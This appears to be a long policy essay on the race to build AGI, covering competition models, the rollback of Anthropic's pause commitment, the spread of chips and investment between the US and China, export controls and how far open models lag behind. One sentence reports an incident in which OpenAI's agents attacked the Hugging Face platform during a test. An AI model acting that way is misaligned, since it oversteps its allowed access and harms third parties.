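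Learning where their rivals stand can make states more careful or less. If they discover that they are far apart, the weaker one has less reason to gamble, but if they discover that they are close, both cut corners. In the example that the researchers plot, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below. The researchers expect leads to be more decisive when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, so a small lead could matter a great deal if AGI comes mainly from making present models larger.

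The researchers illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile program, hoping to persuade the US to give up. The US believed it was far behind and built faster. In 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented some of this buildup. In the space race, by contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the US that it was behind a close rival, and it rushed to launch its own satellite within four months. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't test the model. The missile buildup was also more about numbers than about neglected safety.

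Ignorance also does harm when developers can react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and danger begins when the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of that research. Suppose that racing would make both firms' profits grow by 10% a year and that safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Slowing to the pace of safety research would reduce profit growth by about 5 percentage points, so both firms would be better off slowing down if racing carried a risk of disaster above about 5% a year.

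Even a few firms might race. Racing is the only stable outcome if the danger is low enough, and restraint is the only one if the danger is high enough. In between, both are possible, and the result depends on what each firm expects of the other. Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain, because a firm that can hide its best AI until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is a problem for guarded research, because security that stops rivals from stealing an AI may also stop them from seeing that its owner has slowed down, unless inspectors whom both sides trust can check.

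### Could complete openness end the race?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, agrees that more developers make each one race harder, but disagrees with Bostrom about openness. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab improves its chance of winning a commercial prize by arriving earlier, but all the labs would lose everything in a catastrophe. A lab that speeds up therefore gets the benefit while its rivals bear part of the risk.

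In the main example, three competing labs take 18 months to get through this period. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. Gan takes the 75% as an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so only the direction of the change is useful.

Gan then imagines that every lab publishes every finding immediately. They would all have the same knowledge, so none could win by going faster. Each lab's research would also make every lab's AI more dangerous, including its own, so the lab would face all the danger it created. Even without a common rule, the labs would slow to the pace it would have set.

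Bostrom and Gan disagree about whether a developer can still gain a lead when research is shared. In Bostrom's scenario, developers share most of their ideas, but one can pull ahead by adding the last piece. In Gan's ideal case, no one can pull ahead. Partial openness might therefore be the worst arrangement for safety, because it keeps rivals close together and still gives them a reason to race. In practice, openness is partial. Gan concedes that labs publish late, keep some of their research private, and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they release. A lab that read everyone else's findings and hid its own would restart the race.

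### Assumptions behind the race models

The case for having few developers depends on several assumptions in the 2013 model, and changing them does not always weaken the case.

| Assumption | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| A small lead decides who wins | Cutting corners gains less, and knowing about rivals is more likely to help |
| Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster | Each developer relies partly on the others' precautions and takes fewer of its own |
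| Developers choose their level of safety once | They may keep one another slow, if they can see what the others are doing |
| All developers judge the danger correctly | The most optimistic one takes the greatest risks, and a larger group is more likely to include such a developer |
| No one would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory | A developer with that much hatred would take even greater risks |
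| Changing the number of developers does not change how hostile they are | A merger might frighten rivals and cancel its own benefit |

A company that loses the race would probably still have a powerful system, so the assumption about whose AI can cause a disaster matters a great deal. Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine a race in which the loser's precautions affect the risk. When those precautions matter as much as the winner's, with enmity at 0.9 and neither state knowing its own capability, both states can choose 45% less safety.

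Hostility can also change how a country responds to being behind. According to Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up, so a large lead would be reassuring. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in the same model, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous when hostility is high. A country that is far behind may take the risk because it has little to lose.

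*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, adding firms speeds up development and raises the risk. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they can spend more on safety too. With enough firms, they keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, and taking part gives them a chance to win.

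### Evidence from a laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence of how people behave in such a race. Participants competed in pairs, choosing repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round.

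The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either.

In an analysis of 338 participants, the odds that a player made an unsafe choice were almost twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. This fits the fear that one careless developer makes the others careless, but the researchers had not planned these tests in advance. Every race also had only two players, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether five developers are more dangerous than two, or about how people act when a mistake could harm everyone.

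### Has competition changed what companies do?

Anthropic is the clearest real example. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for developing more dangerous models, included a promise to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company would stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer included that promise, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

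The company cited competition as part of its reason. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's warning that if a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That warning is very close to Bostrom's argument about pausing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

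This case does not prove that Anthropic would have kept its promise without rivals, since a company may find it convenient to blame them. But others in the industry describe the same pressure. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI progress. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described companies that thought a slowdown might soon be necessary but could not risk going first.

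Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic committed on its own to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, but it made limits on the speed of progress depend on coordination among companies, and later among governments.

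White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers supported Amodei's call, although governments were divided. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI went further, saying he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

The models differ on how much a voluntary slowdown by one company would achieve. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, rivals slow down too if a company can convince them that it will be more cautious. In Gan's main example, rivals slow down only partially, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone. In both models, companies have a selfish reason to ask for common rules, which would let them be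 more careful without falling behind.

At the end of September, six large AI and chip companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted a voluntary agreement with the White House called the Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan expects the audits to reduce risk somewhat but not to slow the race, because each company would still gain just as much by going faster.

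All this is better evidence that competition is dangerous than that secrecy is valuable. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their most capable models closed, and they came under competitive pressure anyway. Closing the remaining open projects would remove that pressure only if those projects are what keeps the leading companies from slowing down.

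## Where chips, money, researchers and leading models are

The six companies that accepted the White House accord are all American. If the United States has most of what it takes to build AGI, its government could greatly influence the race by working with a few domestic companies. China is the main test of that idea, because it has far fewer chips and much less private money, yet its best models are only months behind American ones.

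### Three ways to count chips

Most estimates of national computing power come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Epoch converts different chips into a common unit by comparing their top speeds with that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A chip that is half as fast counts as half an H100-equivalent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but cautions that a chip also needs fast memory, good connections to other chips and reliable software.

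One of Epoch AI's methods is to list known clusters, which are groups of AI chips that work together, and estimate the performance of each. In May 2025 it found that about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance was in the US and 15% was in China. Germany, Japan and France, which used to be leaders in scientific supercomputing, had very little.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or installed, then divides them among owners using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total computing power, while Google alone owned about 25%.

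The newest method, from October 2026, uses customs records to track chips. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explains that factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so trade records show where the chips go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines these records with estimates of the chips countries make for themselves.

| Method | What it counts | US share | Chinese share | What it can miss |
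|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, May 2025 | Known clusters, by location | About 75% | 15% | Clusters with no public record |
| Owners, end of 2025 | Chips sold in recent years, by owner | Over 70% for five companies alone | Just over 5% | Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad |
| Customs, 2022 to 2026 | Chips by the country they reach, including Chinese-made ones | 72% | About 10% | Chips rented abroad |

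The 15% and the 5% are compatible because they measure different things at different times. A smuggled chip in a Chinese data center can appear in a list of clusters, but Epoch's ownership estimate does not assign it to China. The list is also incomplete. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because little is public about China's data centers, but China's share could be too high if the list missed even more American chips. Between the two dates, the world's stock of AI computing power grew rapidly, while new US restrictions interrupted Nvidia's official sales to China.

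Smuggling may account for much of the remaining difference. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million worldwide, so China's share of just over 5% is a little more than 1 million. Adding the median estimate raises that share to between 8% and 9%, and adding the highest raises it to about 13%. The customs figure of about 10% falls between the two.

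The American share of computing power is still growing. According to 何, the US acquired 78% of the new computing power in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are slower.

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, owns one of the country's largest AI data centers, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, considered the cooling units on the roofs the best evidence of its size. AI chips produce a lot of heat, so the researchers counted the units in satellite images and calculated how much power the buildings could use. They found four buildings with enough cooling for AI. Colored streaks around the fans in some images showed that they were turning.

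Three of Horinger's buildings were operating, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, partly because the researchers had to infer from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times as many as Horinger. Chinese companies altogether owned about that many at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 in early 2028.

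China is short of chips rather than electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how quickly China is building power plants, including giant floating wind turbines. But *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Huawei's tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI processor quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei would therefore produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia unless it could get foreign memory.

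### Investment and revenue

In 2025, private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the US and $12.4 billion into AI in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures come from *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual report on AI. The US received 83% of the $344.7 billion in private AI investment worldwide, and all countries other than the US and China together received $46.4 billion.

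The ratio overstates the difference in total spending because China also invests through government guidance funds, which aim to earn a return and support state policy. These funds deployed an estimated $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, but the estimate does not separate out AI. If a tenth had gone to AI, that would be about $91 billion over 24 years, less than a third of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. The private investment figures also exclude most of what large companies such as Alibaba and Google spend on their own AI.

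Companies also pay for chips out of revenue, where the gap is large too. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch.

### Leading models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 notable models from the US in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

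These counts come from Epoch, which chooses models that advanced the state of the art, were historically important or are widely cited. A model counts once for each country where at least one of its authors works at an institution, so some models count more than once. A small model with an original design can count as much as a very expensive one. Training compute is concentrated in fewer countries than models are. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, used the same database through August 2026 and found that the US and China accounted for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

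The best American and Chinese models are much closer in quality. Lynch reports that Anthropic's top model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. But this percentage is hard to interpret. The 2025 AI Index measured the gap with Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. On that kind of scale, with scores near 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and the leading model would win about 56% of comparisons. Adding 1,000 points to every score would not change that win rate, but it would shrink the percentage gap to 1.6%.

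Time is a more useful measure of the American lead. In late November 2026, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the lead at three to six months and showed it growing to nine as new US restrictions took effect. This is one commentator's estimate, and it can only cover models whose abilities are known outside the companies that made them. Many of China's best models are open-weight, so the gap between the two countries is partly a gap between open and closed models.

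A lead of three to six months matters little to a business choosing a chatbot, but it could be decisive if Aschenbrenner is right about the intelligence explosion.

### Where researchers live and move

Lynch also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. The AI Index repeats both figures, but its chart plots net flow, the number of people who arrive minus the number who leave. Net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025, a drop of 92%. It can fall because fewer people come or because more people leave, so the chart cannot confirm the 89% fall in arrivals.

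Both measures show that the US attracts far fewer new researchers than it did, but neither shows researchers leaving in large numbers. In 2025 the US still had the largest net gain of the 21 countries in the chart, ahead of Britain at 5.2. The figures are 12-month averages. If they describe monthly flows, the US had a net gain of about 300 people in a year, compared with the 220,520 AI authors and inventors it already had. Weak immigration would take many years to change that total much, although losing a few exceptional people could matter sooner.

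The AI Index says that the US has more AI talent than any other country, but these data leave out researchers in China, so they cannot show how the US compares with China. Among the countries covered, India is second with 50,460 people and Germany third with 48,520.

Other evidence suggests China is very strong in research. It produces more AI publications than any other country and receives more citations for them. China accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. It also received 74% of the AI patents granted that year, compared with 12% for the US. But American patents received 52% of the citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 30%. Patent citations are a disputed measure of influence, partly because inventors tend to cite work from their own country.

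### Why Chinese models are so close

National chip totals exaggerate the difference between individual developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute, all American, together probably used less than half. Much of the rest served cloud customers or ran the systems that choose ads and videos. To match one American developer, a Chinese company would need only a fraction of the total American stock of chips.

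Chinese developers can also remotely use foreign chips they don't own. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, put this remote access at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, roughly as much as Chinese companies owned a year earlier. The forecast for remote access at the end of 2027 was 2.8 million.

A large difference in compute can also mean a fairly short delay. The compute used to train frontier models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute would be about a year and a half behind if nothing else differed. Better methods could shorten that to several months.

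Chinese developers have had a strong reason to find such methods. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how they design models to use less compute and work well on particular chips. Efficient methods can make up for a large difference in model size. By preparing its training data carefully, the American institute Ai2 got results from OLMo 3.1 Think comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (weights).

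Catching up is easier than leading. Parekh writes that Chinese companies have trained their models on the outputs of the best American ones, a method called distillation. Distillation can bring a follower close to the frontier, but a company that reaches the frontier has no better model to copy. China's success at catching up is therefore weaker evidence that it could reach AGI first.

More chips would also help a country after training, because it could run more copies of an AI that does research. Countries whose released models are about equally good may therefore differ greatly in what they could do with AGI.

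### Export controls and the ways around them

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, but enforcement has been incomplete. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers this consistent with large-scale smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips requiring more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. If those chips were as efficient as OpenAI's, they would amount to about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, toward the top of Epoch's estimated range for smuggling through 2025.

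In November 2026 the US tried to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they could not buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters now need a license to supply a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is low, equivalent to about 760 H100s, counting linked data centers together. Data centers that already rent this much to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license or may face restrictions on future supplies.

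The same rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain American companies. It also formally ends an unenforced 2025 regulation that would have controlled exports of some model weights.

The US has been more willing to sell China some older chips directly. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that officials approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. The records are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they do not prove that China received any.

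China has been slow to accept Nvidia's H200 chips. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same peak computing speed as an H100, so this stockpile has more than seven times Horinger's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

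Beijing's reluctance makes sense if it wants Huawei to have customers, because developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented. But Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some, so a complete cutoff from Western chips would slow Chinese AI without stopping it.

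Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates how much American policy could change the gap in AI compute between the US and China. It compares all the AI compute installed in the US with all the compute Chinese companies can use, including chips abroad.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China makes many chips | Gap in 2030 if it makes few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent from large American cloud companies | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
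| Enforce strict limits on renting, smuggling and H200 sales | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

By 2030, China's own factories matter about as much to the compute gap as American policy does. Strict US controls with successful Chinese production would leave the same gap as looser controls with weak production. Rhodium thinks the US will probably choose a policy between strict and looser controls. In every case in the table, the US still has at least three times as much compute as China.

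### Dependence on Taiwan

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost every leading AI chip. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC etches the circuits onto silicon wafers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies three critical components, and TSMC supplies two of them, the wafers and the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory. The third is high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea.

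An entirely American AGI project would therefore still depend on several other countries, including China for some of its materials. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) states that more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to US chipmakers comes from China, and that the country has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. It distinguishes where a company is headquartered from where it produces, and argues that neither alone gives a government control. For example, companies based in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the chain, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one.

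Taiwan has the factories that make AI chips, and the US has the leading designers. The US applies its export rules to many chips made abroad with American technology, so it can restrict what TSMC makes for Chinese companies. Taiwan could in principle withhold chips from the US, but it relies on American protection.

A war or blockade around Taiwan would hurt everyone in the race. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the US to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain, so a blockade meant to slow American AI could do even more damage to China's economy. TSMC has begun production in the US, which should gradually reduce American dependence on Taiwan, but the AI Index still describes the supply chain as fragile.

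### What six other countries have and lack

The countries below have some of the inputs needed to develop AGI. The researcher counts come from the AI Index and cover AI authors and inventors in 2025. The planned data centers are from Epoch's list of clusters, and most of their sizes are rough estimates based on announcements from early or mid-2025.

| Country | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
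| South Korea | Memory-chip factories, five notable models, and a planned 3-gigawatt data center | A large research workforce, with only 5,960 people |
| France | 18,820 researchers, the AI company Mistral, and a planned 1-gigawatt campus | Much computing power now, and its own leading AI chips |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 researchers, a net inflow of talent, and Google DeepMind | Control of DeepMind, which has an American owner, and large amounts of compute |
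| United Arab Emirates | Money, energy, and a planned 5-gigawatt campus | Researchers, with only 3,090, and chips it can buy without US permission |
| India | 50,460 researchers and a planned 1-gigawatt data center | A frontier developer, and the ability to keep its talent, since it has the largest net outflow |
| Japan | Important chipmaking suppliers and many AI patents | A frontier developer, a large AI research workforce, and much AI compute |

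Money could fill some of these gaps. The Emirati campus is the most ambitious project in the table. Epoch very roughly estimates that it could hold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by 2030, as much computing power as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. But American companies would help operate it, and one 1-gigawatt section is planned for OpenAI. If OpenAI trained an AGI there, an American company would probably own the weights and make the most important decisions, even though the computers would be in Abu Dhabi.

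France's planned campus also draws on several countries, with French and Emirati investment and Nvidia chips. Such partnerships bring data centers to a country sooner but make its access to AI depend on its partners. Even a joint project of middle powers would need to buy or design advanced chips.

Governments do not always base their AI plans on the resources they already have. Liu and Turobov reviewed 117 policy and regulatory documents and found that national strategies tend to focus on visible products, such as language models, and overlook materials, packaging and networking equipment. A country that spends heavily on its own chatbot may gain less influence from it than from supplying a component that every frontier developer needs.

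### Concentration in one country, two or many

The US has most of the world's AI computing power, private AI investment and AI revenue. Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip manufacturing is even larger. Almost all frontier models come from the US and China, and China is much closer to the US than other countries are to China. Researchers and suppliers of chipmaking materials and equipment are spread more widely, although a few of those suppliers are very hard to replace.

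The frontier is therefore most concentrated in the ability to train and run models on a huge scale, and least concentrated in the knowledge needed to design them. An American company is the most likely to build AGI if progress depends mainly on compute. China's chances improve if better methods can make up for fewer chips, and so do those of countries with many researchers but little else. Even then, a country that discovered the right method would need enough computers to use it before the US or China copied the idea.

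## How close open models come to the frontier, and who makes them

Open-weight models are the best public evidence of how quickly the knowledge behind frontier models spreads. Estimates of how far open models trail the best closed ones range from about three to ten months.

### Measuring a lag in months

Researchers measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached the open model's current score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that puts models from different years on one scale.

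The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, was the first closed model to score that high, so Kimi was 64 days behind at release. Because no open model beat it in the following month, the lag had grown to 93 days, or about three months, by December 3. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level on June 9, so Ergo was 177 days behind on December 3, or about six months.

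Small choices, such as which date to count from, change the measured lag. Moonshot started selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Counting from that date would cut the initial lag from 64 days to 52.

The choice of benchmarks can matter much more. On Raschka's index, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched OpenAI's GPT-4o when it came out in July 2024, a lag of 71 days. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks and found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 was released in December, seven months after GPT-4o.

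All these figures describe the past. Kimi's 93 days measure how old its level of ability is, but not how long open models will take to match Claude Fable 5.2, which led Raschka's chart in December with a score of 368.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI calculated the average lag between open and closed models from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

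The average lag depends heavily on the word "clearly". Scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule favors open models. If an open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months.

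The lag is also longer on benchmarks whose questions are secret. Developers can train a model on public questions, on purpose or by accident, which inflates its score. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model passing a certain score and an open model doing the same. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

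The figure from private benchmarks may be somewhat too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and these companies sometimes run the models badly. OpenAI also had access to one of the supposedly private benchmarks, which could have raised the closed models' scores.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided the hosting problem by running open models on its own servers, and it still found an open model further behind on a secret test than on a public one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes two software engineering tests. On the public one, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On the secret one, where models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The tests involve different tasks, so training on public questions may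 not explain the whole difference. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

The lag also depends on the skill being tested. On Raschka's general index, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at its release. But Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% on tests of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

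Longer tasks may widen the gap as well. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the long attack. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3.

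| What the estimate uses | Open model or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| One general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months |
| The same index | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 6 months |
| Many benchmarks, averaged over time | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Nine public benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
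| US government tests of general ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| British cybersecurity tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| A cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Kimi K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the gap on private tests since the middle of the year, though evidence from real use suggests some caution. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, it scored 65.7%, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. But it came 13th among all models, and first among open ones, in a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions in which people used AI agents for their own work. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports both results. AGI would have to handle long and unfamiliar tasks, so six months or more is probably a better estimate of the lag than Raschka's three.

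### The models nobody outside can test

Every estimate leaves out models that developers have kept private, because researchers can date a score only once they can test the model or read published results. For example, Epoch's database lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no overall score.

Suppose a closed developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model released in July matches it. The lag between releases is three months, but the closed developer was six months ahead. Open developers may also hold back finished models, so the real lead could be shorter, but nobody outside the companies knows.

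Developers have reasons to delay releasing a model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organizations, which used it to find and fix security flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a head start for defenders. It lasted about five months before an open model had similarly strong hacking abilities. A company that built AGI would have an even stronger reason to wait, since it could use the AGI for its own research before anyone else knew about it.

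### Models built across borders

Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon each built their open models alone, in one country. Foreigners can download the weights, but they had no say in the training. Projects that countries build together are much rarer and much smaller.

The best-known is BLOOM, which a volunteer collaboration called BigScience released in July 2022. More than 1,000 researchers from over 70 countries took part. Together they chose training data covering 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and they discussed the project's ethics. France provided the computing power, worth about €3 million, on a public supercomputer near Paris, where training used 384 chips for almost four months. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, about the same as OpenAI's original GPT-3, which was then two years old, and performed roughly as well in English. BigScience showed that an international group could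 train a large model in public, but it did not build a series of larger ones.

Europe has the most substantial recent projects. Research groups and companies in Portugal, Britain, France and the Netherlands built EuroLLM, which covers all 24 official languages of the European Union and 11 others. They trained it on a public supercomputer in Barcelona. Its largest version has 22 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Size is only a rough guide to a model's quality, but a model more than 100 times smaller is not near the frontier.

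OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025, brings together 20 European universities, companies and supercomputing centers. Its three-year budget of €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the European Union, is far below the cost of a single leading model, though public supercomputers are supposed to supply most of the computing power outside that budget. The European projects aim to serve languages that American and Chinese companies neglect and to publish everything needed to study the result. They are a reasonable way to do that, but they lack the resources to build AGI.

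### What outsiders add after release

Open models become more international after release. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) covers 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads and American developers for 16%. Much of the rest went to models from independent developers and online communities. Many of these people compress large models to run on cheaper machines or adapt them to new tasks, without ever training one from scratch.

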